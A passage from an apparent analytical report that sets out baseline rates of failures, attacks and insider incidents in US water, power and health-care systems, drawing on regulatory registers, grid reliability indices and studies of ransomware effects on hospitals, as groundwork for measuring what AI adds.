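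In 2024, EPA's Inspector General scanned 1,062 drinking-water systems serving 193 million people and found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, about 9%, which serve about 27 million customers. Such scans cover only equipment exposed to the internet, and they don't show whether a weakness would give an attacker access to the pumps.

The causes overlap. An outsider who logs in with the password 1111 commits a conventional attack, but it depends on the utility's earlier negligence. This affects estimates of what AI adds, because a model that writes scripts helps an attacker little where the password is 1111 and more where the utility has secured its systems. A utility can also lower its own base rate at little expense by fixing such lapses, however attackers' tools change.

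### The baseline for water

The table combines the American figures. The last two rows have too few events to estimate a rate. When only one event is observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over the same period runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The row for outbreaks other than *Legionella* has few events, but enough to be usable. All the counts predate the attacks that CBS News reported in at least a dozen states in the summer of 2026.

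| Event class | Yearly count | Exposure | Rate | Typical severity | Quality of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water main breaks | About 244,000 | 2.2 million miles of main | 11.1 per 100 miles a year; 1.6 per system-year | A few streets without water for hours | Voluntary survey; the rate is fair, the total uncertain |
| Boil-water advisories | At least 4,036 (2021) | 152,000 system-years | At least 0.027 per system-year | Days of boiling water, mostly as a precaution | Poor; 20 states answered |
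| Systems with a health-based violation | 6,045 (2023) | 148,541 system-years | 0.041 per system-year | A limit exceeded or treatment missed, usually with no known illness | Good; mandatory register, but late and blind to skipped tests |
| Outbreaks from public systems | About 29 (172 in 2015–2020) | 912,000 system-years over the six years | 1 per 5,300 system-years | A few people ill, with some deaths from *Legionella* | Voluntary; 28 states |
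| The same, without *Legionella* | 2 (12 in 2015–2020) | 912,000 system-years over the six years | 1 per 76,000 system-years | Mostly stomach illness | Voluntary; small count |
| Insider failures | One well-documented case (2019) | 152,000 system-years a year | Too sparse | Plant shut down, one filter off | Court records of a single case |
| Conventional attacks on controls | One campaign, at least 34 devices (from late 2023) | 152,000 system-years a year | Too sparse | Manual operation, supply maintained at Aliquippa | Agency advisories and press; Oldsmar in dispute |

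## Power: how often supply fails, and from what causes

Most American electric utilities record every outage that lasts more than five minutes and report the year's total as two averages, so the base rate for power is much firmer than the one for water. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the number of interruptions that the average customer has in a year, and the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the number of minutes that customer spends without power:

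SAIFI = customer interruptions / customers served

SAIDI = customer-minutes without power / customers served

Suppose a utility with 10,000 customers has three outages in a year. A failed transformer cuts off 2,000 customers for 90 minutes, a fallen branch cuts off 500 for four hours, and a hurricane cuts off 6,000 for 20 hours. Without the hurricane, there are 2,500 customer interruptions and 300,000 customer-minutes without power, so SAIFI is 0.25 and SAIDI is 30 minutes. Including the hurricane raises SAIFI to 0.85, more than three times as high, and SAIDI to 750 minutes, 25 times as high.

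Utilities therefore publish both figures twice, with and without "major events". Under the industry standard, a major event day is a day when the average outage time exceeds a threshold that the utility calculates from its previous five years. Other utilities use their own definitions. The national averages below come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) table *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State*, which covers about 95% of customers.

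| US average | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| SAIDI with major events | 342 minutes | 611.3 minutes |
| SAIDI without major events | 118.4 minutes | 126 minutes |
| SAIFI with major events | 1.333 | 1.521 |
| SAIFI without major events | 0.999 | 1.043 |

The jump in 2024 came mostly from hurricanes. EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) attributes 80% of that year's outage hours to major events such as Beryl, Helene and Milton. In South Carolina, which Helene hit badly, the average outage time per customer (SAIDI) rose from 167 minutes to 3,137, but it fell slightly when major events are excluded.

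An attack that blacked out a city for a day would almost certainly make that day a major event day for the local utility. SAIDI without major events would then exclude the outage, and in SAIDI with major events, outages from storms would far outweigh it. A flat SAIDI without major events therefore doesn't show that AI has not made attacks worse, because that series leaves out the worst attacks.

The steady figure of about two hours a year also applies only to the mainland. In Puerto Rico, the average customer was without power for 36 hours in 2025 excluding major events, which added another 23 hours, according to EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026). If AI added one hour a year to ordinary outages, the increase would be about 50% on the mainland and under 3% in Puerto Rico.

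### What causes the large disturbances

Most outages start close to the customer. *Distribution system versus bulk power system* (Eto, LaCommare and colleagues, 2019) compared outages that started in the local distribution system with those that started in the high-voltage network that feeds it, using 2014 data from 90 utilities serving 45% of US customers. The local system accounted for at least 94% of outage minutes and 92% of interruptions. Operators run the high-voltage network so that it can lose one or two major components without cutting anyone off, so outages that start there are rare and, when they happen, often large.

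Utilities report large power failures to the US Department of Energy on Form OE-417, the *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*. The reporting threshold depends on the cause. An uncontrolled loss of supply is reportable if it reaches 300 megawatts for 15 minutes, whereas a physical attack or cyber event is reportable if it could affect the system, even if nobody loses power. The register may therefore omit a storm that damages equipment but cuts off few people, and may well include a bullet hole in a transformer that keeps running.

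Golan and Mohammadi (2022), in *Mapping Disruption Sources in the Power Grid and Implications for Resilience*, analysed 2,286 of these reports from 2012 to 2021, about 229 a year. Three groups of causes accounted for 76% of them: severe weather and natural disasters; physical attack, vandalism and sabotage; and system operations, which includes operators' emergency measures such as cutting off some customers to keep the rest supplied. People caused slightly more than half of all the events, but nature caused about two thirds of those that may have left customers without power. These shares are approximate because Golan and Mohammadi assigned causes using assumed probabilities and kept events whose losses the utility had marked as unknown. They also suspect that utilities over-report physical attacks, since suspected attacks count too.

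The register is less useful for equipment failure and human error, which can be recorded under broad labels such as "system operations". Earlier studies that Golan and Mohammadi review looked at overlapping outages on high-voltage lines. Lightning started the most clusters of these outages, but failed substation equipment, followed by human error, more often caused the lasting outages. A single mistake can cause a large outage. In September 2025, maintenance work on high-voltage lines in Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula shut down nine power plants and left more than 2 million customers without power, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA).

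The count of deliberate incidents depends on which labels an analyst includes. Axios' *Attacks on power grid raise alarm among top officials* (2023) found 80 acts of vandalism, 57 reports of suspicious activity, 25 physical attacks and one act of sabotage in the 2022 filings. Suspicious activity can mean someone taking photographs of a substation. All four labels together give 163 incidents, while attacks and sabotage alone give 26. *U.S. Power Resilience for 2002–2019* (2021) combines vandalism, cyberattacks and sabotage into one category, "human attack". Most of that total is vandalism, so a rise in AI-assisted intrusions would be hard to see in it.

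Reports of physical attacks and threats are increasing. The trade publication RTO Insider (2023) reported a 77% rise in incidents of deliberate physical damage in 2022. *Tensions at home and abroad pose growing threat to US grid* (Morehouse, 2024) gives a record 185 reports for 2023, mostly of physical attacks or threats. Some of the growth is probably real, but changes in reporting habits can produce the same pattern. WECC, the reliability body for western North America, counts 220 physical security incidents in 2024, up from 107, and attributes most of the rise to one company that reported many more minor incidents (*State of the Interconnection 2025*, 2025). WECC adds that the vast majority of the incidents the industry graded in 2024 had no effect on the grid. Eto and colleagues describe an earlier case, in which researchers found worsening reliability in emergency reports during a period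 when reporting had become mandatory.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces standards for the high-voltage grid, keeps separate records. Its *2025 State of Reliability*, which covers 2024, identifies weather as still the greatest risk. Events unrelated to weather rarely reach category 3, the middle of NERC's five grades of severity. There were two between 2020 and 2024, and with so few the true rate could be anywhere from one in 12 years to more than one a year. Operators had to cut off customers deliberately for 22, 71, 56.5, 0 and 0.4 hours in those five years. The average is 30 hours a year, but only 2020 came close to it. Because the hours vary so much, a company that installed an AI forecasting tool in January 2023 could have claimed a large improvement even if the tool had no effect.

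NERC's next edition, published in June 2026, covers 2025. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), NERC found that unplanned failures made conventional power plants unavailable 9.2% of the time, against a historical norm of 7–8%. Coal and gas plants account for most of the increase. According to Utility Dive, NERC noted that most large coal units are over 40 years old and that owners now start and stop them far more often than their designers intended. The edition also covers sudden drops in data-centre load, but the ageing plants would have raised the base rate of shortfalls in 2025 even without AI.

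### Iberia, 28 April 2025

At 12:32 on 28 April 2025, generators in Spain began to disconnect from the grid. About 90 seconds later, mainland Spain and Portugal had no power. The trade site Digital Substation reports a loss of 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, all of the demand in both countries. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, published the final investigation in March 2026. Experts from two operators outside the affected area chaired the 49-member panel, which included grid operators and regulators. The panel found no single cause and instead listed oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differences in voltage regulation, rapid cuts in output, generator disconnections, and uneven ability to stabilise the system.

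These faults interact through voltage, which operators must hold within a narrow band. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the power in an alternating current that moves back and forth between equipment without doing any work. Long lines that carry little electricity produce reactive power, which pushes the voltage up, and generators or other devices have to absorb the surplus. When plants cut their output quickly, the lines carry less and the voltage tends to rise. Oscillations, or swings in power and voltage across the network, make the voltage harder to hold steady. If it passes a safety limit, generators disconnect automatically to prevent damage. Each disconnection may remove some capacity to absorb reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

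ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls this the first blackout in continental Europe to involve rising voltage and a cascade of disconnecting generators. Three of the panel's factors (the gaps in control, the differing practices and the uneven ability to stabilise) were lasting conditions of the system, so multiplying probabilities as if every factor were an independent chance event would have made the blackout seem almost impossible. For example, five independent factors, each present on one day in 100, would coincide about once in 27 million years. If three of them were always present and the other two still occurred independently on one day in 100, all five would coincide about once in 27 years.

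The blackout counts as a negligent failure, although the practices behind it had worked every day before. It was far larger than any blackout that a known attacker has caused by gunfire or hacking.

### Gunfire at substations

In April 2013 one or more attackers fired on the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California. The damage came to an estimated $15 million, but operators rerouted power and avoided a widespread blackout, so the loss in customer-hours was close to zero. Federal regulators responded by ordering the industry to write new rules for physical security. Nobody had been arrested a decade later, according to the military news site SOFREP.

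On 3 December 2022 attackers shot at two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina. More than 45,000 customers lost power, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Duke restored the last of them about four days later. If all 45,000 had waited that long, the loss would have been 4.3 million customer-hours, but many got their power back sooner. Morabito, a reporter at the television station WCNC Charlotte, reviewed federal data and found no other reported attack in recent years that affected as many customers.

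The United States has about 145 million electricity customers, according to EIA's *Average frequency and duration of electric distribution outages vary by states*, which uses data from around 2016. Outside major events, each loses power for an average of 126 minutes a year, which adds up to about 830,000 customer-hours a day nationwide. The Moore County attack therefore caused at most as many lost customer-hours as the country loses in five ordinary days. Ten attacks of that size in one year would add no more than 18 minutes to the national SAIDI, which rose by 269 minutes between 2023 and 2024 because of the weather. National averages would not reveal even a tenfold rise in the worst kind of physical attack, so detecting one requires counting the attacks themselves.

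### Insiders

The American registers contain almost no information about insider failures. Form OE-417 classifies an event by what happened, such as vandalism or sabotage, not by whether the person responsible worked for the utility. Axios noted that the Department of Energy doesn't track how many incidents lead to prosecution. Nobody has established who fired the shots at Metcalf, so nobody can say whether that was a conventional attack or an insider failure. Cases involving employees may well be in the register under other labels, so an analyst would be wrong to record a rate of zero.

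AI could affect failures caused by insiders before anyone has measured their base rate. *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025), given to a House subcommittee in December, describes thousands of North Korean operatives who use false identities and AI tools to get remote jobs at North American companies. Ball heads the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), where North American utilities share threat reports. An operative who used such a job at a utility to cause damage would count as an insider, and AI would have helped them get hired.

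### Cyberattacks that reached the power supply

Cyberattacks have cut off electricity in Ukraine, but Ball testified that no loss of supply in North America had been attributable to one. Counting from E-ISAC's founding in 1999, that is about 26 years without an event. The rule of three then gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.12 events a year for the whole continent, or one every eight or nine years. The earliest years are weak evidence about today's attackers, and using only the last ten raises the limit to 0.3 a year.

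On 23 December 2015 a blackout in the Ivano-Frankivsk region of western Ukraine cut power to up to 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies for about three hours (Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026). The loss was at most 675,000 customer-hours, less than the United States loses on an ordinary day. Their paper, *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, calls it the first confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack and notes that public reporting attributes it to Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. In December 2016 a second attack cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2020 the US Department of Justice charged six Russian military intelligence officers with a series of attacks that included both blackouts. The charges are a firm attribution by one government, but no court has tried the case. Both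 attacks were conventional, since the language models that now write scripts for attackers did not yet exist.

The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 was broader but did less harm. It hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but electricity and heat kept flowing. The attribution is less settled than for Ukraine. The security company ESET blamed Sandworm with medium confidence, while Poland's national computer emergency team linked the attackers' infrastructure to a different Russian group. The attack would be one of the largest cases on record in a count of intrusions into control equipment, but it would not appear in a count of supply interruptions.

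Evidence about the British case is thinner still. In August 2026 the Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a UK power plant and that the plant had shut down for four days. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) repeats the newspaper's statement that the wider power supply was unaffected. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind that summer's attacks on American water systems. He also said that key details were unknown, including the type of plant and which devices the hackers had reached. The American attacks involved equipment for which hackers had an AI-written script, but a link between the attackers would not establish whether AI played any part at the British plant.

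Counts of cyber intrusions, like counts of physical attacks, depend on the register. In 2024, four cyber intrusions on the western grid were reported on Form OE-417. In 2025, NERC received one report for the whole continent under its cyber-incident standard, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider (2026). These figures don't establish a trend because the reporting rules differ. Waterfall Security, which sells protection for industrial systems, counts cyber incidents with physical effects across heavy industry and infrastructure worldwide in its *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026). Its total fell from 76 in 2024 to 57 in 2025, mostly because of fewer ransomware attacks. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

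The absence of blackouts also doesn't show that attackers can't cause them. Ball told Congress that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, seeks lasting access to networks that it could later use for disruption. A group waiting inside a network adds nothing to the count of outages. The count could then jump because a government decided to use that access, with or without help from AI.

### The baseline for power

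The table uses EIA's older total of 145 million customers, so the rates per million customers are approximate. The outage figures are from 2024, an unusually bad year for hurricanes.

| Event class | Yearly count | Exposure | Rate | Typical severity | Quality of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions outside major events | About 151 million customer interruptions (2024) | 145 million customer-years | 1.04 interruptions and 126 minutes per customer-year | About two hours | Good; covers 95% of customers |
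| Interruptions in major events | About 69 million customer interruptions (2024) | 145 million customer-years | 0.48 interruptions and 485 minutes per customer-year | About 17 hours | Good, but varies greatly from year to year |
| Disturbances reported on Form OE-417 | About 229 (2,286 in 2012–2021) | 1.45 billion customer-years over the ten years | 1.6 per million customer-years | From no loss of supply to millions of customers | Mandatory; thresholds differ by cause |
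| Category 3 events unrelated to weather | 0.4 (2 in 2020–2024) | Five years of the North American grid | 0.4 a year | Middle of NERC's five grades | Official; very small count |
| Physical attacks, vandalism, sabotage and suspicious activity | 163 (2022) | 145 million customer-years | 1.1 per million customer-years | Usually no loss; 45,000 customers in Moore County | Mandatory; probably over-reported |
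| Insider failures | No separate count | 145 million customer-years a year | Unknown | Unknown | Register does not identify insiders |
| Cyberattacks that cut supply in North America | 0 up to December 2025 | About 26 years of the North American grid | Below about 0.12 a year, at 95% confidence | No case; up to 225,000 customers for three hours in Ukraine | Official testimony; depends on detection and attribution |

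## Health care: how often systems fail, and from what causes

No U.S. registry counts the hours in which hospitals could not treat patients. Hospitals must report breaches of patient data to the government but not interruptions in care, so the closest health care equivalent to the power-outage index SAIDI is the counts that researchers assemble from news reports.

Health care also needs two baselines, one for system outages and one for clinical errors. In an outage, computers, power or equipment stop, and patients wait or go elsewhere. In a clinical error, a clinician makes the wrong diagnosis even though the systems are working. Ransomware that criminals write with AI would add to outages, while a model that reads scans could raise or lower the number of clinical errors. Outage rates are per hospital-year and error rates are per patient, so they can't be added into a single failure rate.

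### Closures without an attacker

The longest record of ordinary closures comes from the Netherlands. Klokman, Barten and colleagues searched news from 2000 to 2019 for sudden events that closed a hospital department or forced an evacuation (*A scoping review of internal hospital crises and disasters in the Netherlands*, 2021). They found 134, an average yearly risk of 6.9% per hospital, or about one event every 14 years. The search found no cyberattacks. Information technology (IT) failures caused 33 of the events, other technical faults 29, fires 24 and power failures 21.

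Seventeen of the 21 power failures started outside the hospital. The utility's outage figures would also include these power cuts, so adding the previous section's power baseline to the health baseline would count them twice. Hospitals have emergency generators, so a closure usually needed a second fault. In nine cases, a technical fault followed the outside power cut and the hospital's internal supply then failed.

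The number of events also rose, from 32 in the first decade to 102 in the second, and IT failures rose from one to 32. Hospitals had come to depend more on computers, but news coverage had probably also become easier to search, and it isn't clear from the study how much each contributed to the rise. By 2019 the yearly risk was 16.1%. An analyst who compared the risk after an AI system was installed in 2020 with the 20-year average would blame the system for a rise that happened before it was installed.

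*When disasters strike the emergency department* describes how one faulty hardware component disabled network drives, image processing and wireless internet at a 1,065-bed trauma centre in January 2018. The hospital turned away emergency patients for five hours, for the first time in its history. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* covers a 2016 failure of an English laboratory system that disrupted two large teaching hospitals for three weeks.

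### What the breach register counts

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the main official record in the United States, a register of breaches. Its *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* lists 663 breaches in 2024 that each exposed the data of at least 500 people, and 74,299 smaller ones. Hacking accounted for 81% of the large breaches and 99% of the people they affected.

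Even the direction of the trend depends on whether breaches are counted by the year they occurred or the year HHS received the report. The number of large breaches that occurred fell by 9%, from 732 in 2023 to 663 in 2024. But HHS received reports of 742 large breaches in 2024 and 776 in 2025, and Van Alstin's *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* describes 2025 as the third straight year of increases. The 2026 figures aren't usable yet because HHS was still adding breaches for March in June, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Data Breach Statistics*.

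HHS has no category for breaches by insiders. The closest is "unauthorized access or disclosure", which accounted for 16% of the large breaches in 2024 (108) and 94% of the small ones (69,773). Both shares probably overstate insider failures, because the category mixes deliberate acts with mistakes. In the largest case that year, a contractor accidentally posted the records of about 483,000 people on its website. Many of the small cases were letters, faxes or test results that went to the wrong person.

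The deliberate cases include employees who looked up the records of co-workers, relatives and friends. If this snooping happened mainly in electronic medical records, where 20% of the small breaches took place, it accounts for at most about 15,000 small breaches a year.

Snooping and data theft harm patients' privacy but don't close the emergency department. An employee who disabled the hospital's systems would disrupt care, a harm the register has no field for. The 16% therefore can't serve as a baseline for such disruption by insiders, and the health care record, like the one for power, has no other data on it.

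### Counting ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) combines the HHS register with a security company's records, news reports and hackers' own posts. It reports 374 attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021, 82 of them involving hospitals. The annual number rose from 43 to 91 over that period. At least 166 attacks (44%) disrupted care. Where the length of the disruption was known, it averaged 15.8 days. HHS had no record of 84 of the attacks.

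*Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, counts 74 attacks that hit 163 hospitals, about 4% of the US total, over the same six years. That implies roughly 24,500 hospital-years of exposure and a rate of one hospital hit per 150 hospital-years. The Dutch rate for closures of all kinds is ten times as high, though the countries and the thresholds differ.

The rate also varies between hospitals. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* found that attacked hospitals were larger than others and more likely to be profitable and to provide trauma care. The rate is probably higher than the average of one per 150 years for a large city hospital, and lower for a small rural one.

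Van Alstin reports the newest count, in which the Health Management Academy, an industry group, found 65 cyberattacks that disrupted hospital care between January 2022 and September 2026, about 14 a year. Staff had to work on paper in 58 of them, and hospitals postponed treatment in 28 and diverted ambulances in 26. The yearly number rose from 11 in 2022 to a peak of 21 the year after, then fell to 13 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The first nine months of 2026 added eight more. Chance alone could produce this much variation even if the underlying rate were constant.

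These figures show no increase in the years when attackers began to use language models, but a modest one would not have been detectable. By the formula in the first section, detecting a rise from 14 to 17 attacks a year would take about 13 years. The count also includes only attacks whose effects on patients became public.

McGlave and colleagues found news reports of diverted ambulances or delayed care in 31 of the attacks they studied, or about five a year. The newer count gives between 28 and 54 such attacks, or 6 to 11 a year, depending on how many hospitals both diverted ambulances and postponed treatment. The yearly number of serious attacks may therefore have barely increased between the two periods, or it may have doubled.

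The attacks vary even more in size, though each counts as one attack. In May 2024 a single attack on a national hospital system took electronic records offline at about 140 hospitals, nearly as many as the 74 attacks from 2016 to 2021 reached combined. The attack on the University of New Mexico's health system on 26 October 2026 was much smaller. According to *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026), managers told staff to unplug their desktop computers, and the hospitals diverted ambulances for about two hours and cancelled outpatient surgery for the rest of the day.

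### Patients in hospital when an attack began

The best evidence on whether these attacks kill patients comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), the final version of the working paper that gave the count of 74 attacks. The study links the attacks to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. It compares each attacked hospital with hospitals in the same state but in a different local market, because hospitals in the same market take in the attacked hospital's patients and would make a poor comparison.

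Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), a blog post that reprints the paper's abstract, reports that the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%.

The researchers studied patients already in the hospital when the attack began because a hospital under attack may turn away its sickest new arrivals, which would distort any comparison of people admitted later. Patients still in the hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home. At the matched hospitals, which were not attacked, their death rate was 2.8 percentage points higher. The researchers therefore measured this gap at both groups of hospitals and subtracted the matched hospitals' gap from the attacked hospitals'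 gap. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the gap would have been the same in both groups without the attack.

In the appendix to their paper, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay estimate 1.27 extra deaths per 100 Medicare patients who were in hospital when an attack began, on a base of 3.7. The standard error is 0.44, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.1. That is one extra death for every 79 patients, but the true figure could be anywhere from one in 240 to one in 47. Using a second comparison group, hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, the estimate is 1.40. When the researchers left out the two largest attacks, the first estimate fell only to 1.15, but its interval then just included zero.

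The working paper had found a smaller increase, 0.77 points, before the researchers matched the comparison hospitals more closely. It also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Attacks may have delayed discharges, so some very ill patients died in hospital instead of at home, or they may have brought some deaths forward by a few weeks. Alternatively, a real effect may have been too small to detect among the many deaths after discharge. The rise in hospital deaths is good evidence that attacks harm patients, but weaker evidence of how many years of life patients lose.

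Deaths at neighbouring hospitals did not clearly rise. For WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that hit England's National Health Service, *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found fewer admissions at infected hospitals and no increase in deaths, though it calls mortality a crude measure of harm.

SecureWorld (2024) reports an earlier estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, or about seven to eleven a year. The published version reports a larger effect, which would raise that number, and counting patients outside Medicare would raise it further.

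### The CrowdStrike update

The largest negligent failure in the recent record happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to its Falcon software, which protects computers from attackers. A programming error in the update crashed Windows machines, and technicians had to repair each one by hand.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the outage's effect on hospitals. They used a system they had already built to detect ransomware by checking which hospital computers respond over the internet. Every three hours, it scanned the internet addresses of hospitals that use Epic, a widely used brand of patient-record software. Every two and a half hours, it queried the connection points through which Epic exchanges records with other programs. They counted a hospital as disrupted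 if the number of responding addresses deviated from its two-week average by at least two standard deviations, or if its connection point stopped responding.

Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had a disruption. The researchers examined 1,098 affected services by hand and classified 239 (22%) as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring, scans and patient records. Another 631 were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or could not be identified. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, while 8% took more than 48 hours.

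Some of the 759 hospitals would probably have counted as disrupted on an ordinary day. If the number of responding addresses followed a normal distribution, a drop of at least two standard deviations would appear by chance at about 2% of hospitals, or about 50, in each scan. For the record connections, the researchers measured the ordinary level directly and found about 6 failures a day in the two weeks before the update, compared with 128 on the day.

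The study has other limits that matter more. It covers only hospitals that use Epic, and its method can't easily detect services behind firewalls or in the cloud. The researchers didn't ask clinicians at the affected hospitals whether they had found a way to keep working, and they collected no patient data, so the number of people harmed is unknown.

One faulty file reached more than four times as many hospitals in a morning as ransomware had in six years. But if even half of the 163 ransomware victims lost the average 15.8 days, they lost about 1,300 hospital-days in total. The 759 hospitals the file reached would have lost only 759 even if each had been down for a full day, and most recovered much sooner. As with the Unitronics controllers, the baseline should record the faulty file as one common-mode failure, not 759 independent ones.

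### Change Healthcare

In February 2024, a ransomware attack on one supplier, Change Healthcare, had a similar reach. The company is a clearinghouse, which passes claims and payments between care providers and insurers. *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) reports that the attack disrupted care nationwide and cost $2.4 billion to deal with. A hospital could be unable to bill for its work even if its own computers were secure.

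The failure records represent this attack poorly. It is one of 663 breaches in the HHS register but accounts for about 79% of the people affected that year. HHS lists only two breaches from clearinghouses, affecting about 227,000 people, so it must have counted this one under contractors to other health organisations. The Health Management Academy's count of 65 attacks excludes suppliers.

The American Hospital Association notes that the company revised the number of people affected from 100 million to 190 million and then to 192.7 million. These figures count people whose data was exposed, not patients who went without a prescription or an operation because a claim did not go through.

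### Clinical error, the second baseline

People often judge diagnostic AI against doctors' mistakes, but estimates of how often doctors misdiagnose vary widely. The most prominent estimate is in *Burden of Serious Harms from Diagnostic Error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023), which found that misdiagnosis kills about 371,000 Americans a year and permanently disables about 424,000, a total of 795,000 with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000.

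The researchers estimated the number of these cases rather than counting them. They started from about 13.7 million new cases a year of major vascular disease, infection and cancer. From earlier studies, they estimated that doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in 11.1% of them and that 4.4% of all the patients suffer serious harm as a result. That gives about 600,000 people, which they scaled up to cover other diseases. More conservative assumptions lowered the final total to 549,000.

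The dispute is sharpest over emergency departments. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, a 2022 review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, estimated that errors occur in 5.7% of visits and cause about 250,000 deaths a year. Emergency physicians objected that the death figure rested on one Canadian study, in which one of 503 patients died after a possible misdiagnosis. Applying that proportion to 130 million visits does give about 250,000 deaths, but because it is based on a single death, the confidence interval runs from under 10,000 to about 1.4 million.

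Another objection is that some misdiagnosed patients might have died soon even with the right diagnosis. Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, asked doctors to review deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. The reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable. After accounting for how ill the patients already were and for disagreement between reviewers, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived three more months in good cognitive health with the best care. The study is old and covered all kinds of medical error, but the objection applies to any estimate that assumes a better diagnosis would have saved every misdiagnosed patient who died.

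An AI developer can exploit this uncertainty. A tool that missed 8% of dangerous diseases would look better than doctors when compared with the 11.1% figure and worse when compared with the 5.7% figure. The second comparison would be invalid because the 5.7% is a share of all visits, including those for sprained ankles. The fair comparison is with clinicians who see the same patients and have the same information.

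Even if ransomware killed 100 people a year and misdiagnosis killed only a tenth of the published estimate, misdiagnosis would still kill more than 300 times as many people. A small rise or fall in diagnostic accuracy could therefore affect total deaths more than a large change in the number of attacks on hospitals.

### The baseline for health care

The American rates per hospital-year assume about 4,100 hospitals, the number implied by the 4% share above.

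| Event class | Yearly count | Exposure | Rate | Typical severity | Quality of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden closures in Dutch hospitals | 6.7 (134 in 2000–2019) | About 1,900 hospital-years | 1 per 14 hospital-years | Emergency department closed in 72% of cases | News search; part of the rise may be better coverage |
| US hospitals hit by ransomware | About 27 (163 in 2016–2021) | About 24,500 hospital-years | 1 per 150 hospital-years | About a fifth fewer patients in the first week | Research database; partly from the press |
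| Cyberattacks that disrupted US hospital care | About 14 (65 from January 2022 to September 2026) | About 19,500 hospital-years | At least 1 attack per 300 hospital-years | Work on paper; ambulances diverted in 40% of cases | Public reports only; suppliers excluded |
| Faulty update from a shared supplier | One event (July 2024) | 2,232 hospitals observed | Too sparse | 759 hospitals disrupted, mostly for a few hours | Outside scans; no patient data |
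| Attack on a shared supplier | One event (February 2024) | The whole US health system | Too sparse | Claims and care disrupted nationwide | Good on data exposed, poor on care |
| Insider disruption of care | No separate count | About 4,100 hospital-years a year | Unknown | Unknown | Register records data breaches only |
| Serious harm from misdiagnosis | About 600,000 (795,000 with other diseases) | 13.7 million new cases of major vascular disease, infection and cancer | 4.4% of cases | Death or permanent disability | Model built on earlier studies; disputed |

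Customer-hours are a good measure of water and power outages because a household either has service or doesn't. They don't work for hospitals, where an hour without records may not harm most patients but could kill one who needed a scan. They also can't measure data exposure. The Change Healthcare breach affected more people than the United States has electricity customers, but that doesn't make it worse than a national blackout.

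Deaths are hard to compare across the three sectors because each sector's figures are produced differently. Health departments count deaths in outbreaks they have investigated. The ransomware deaths are a statistical excess over those at comparison hospitals, and the diagnostic deaths come from multiplying estimates. The power indices, SAIFI and SAIDI, don't include deaths, so a person who dies when a home ventilator stops in a blackout adds only minutes to the total. The three sectors could most easily share a measure of how long service is interrupted at each site, but US hospitals don't have to report it.

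## What incident databases count and what they miss

Two kinds of record can help estimate how often AI causes failures in water, power or health care. Failure registers, such as the federal lists of drinking-water violations and power disturbances, have legal thresholds and known populations, but no field for AI. AI incident databases collect reported harms involving AI, mostly from the press, and describe AI's part in each event. But reporting to them is voluntary, and the number of AI systems running at the time of the events is unknown.

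### How an event enters each database

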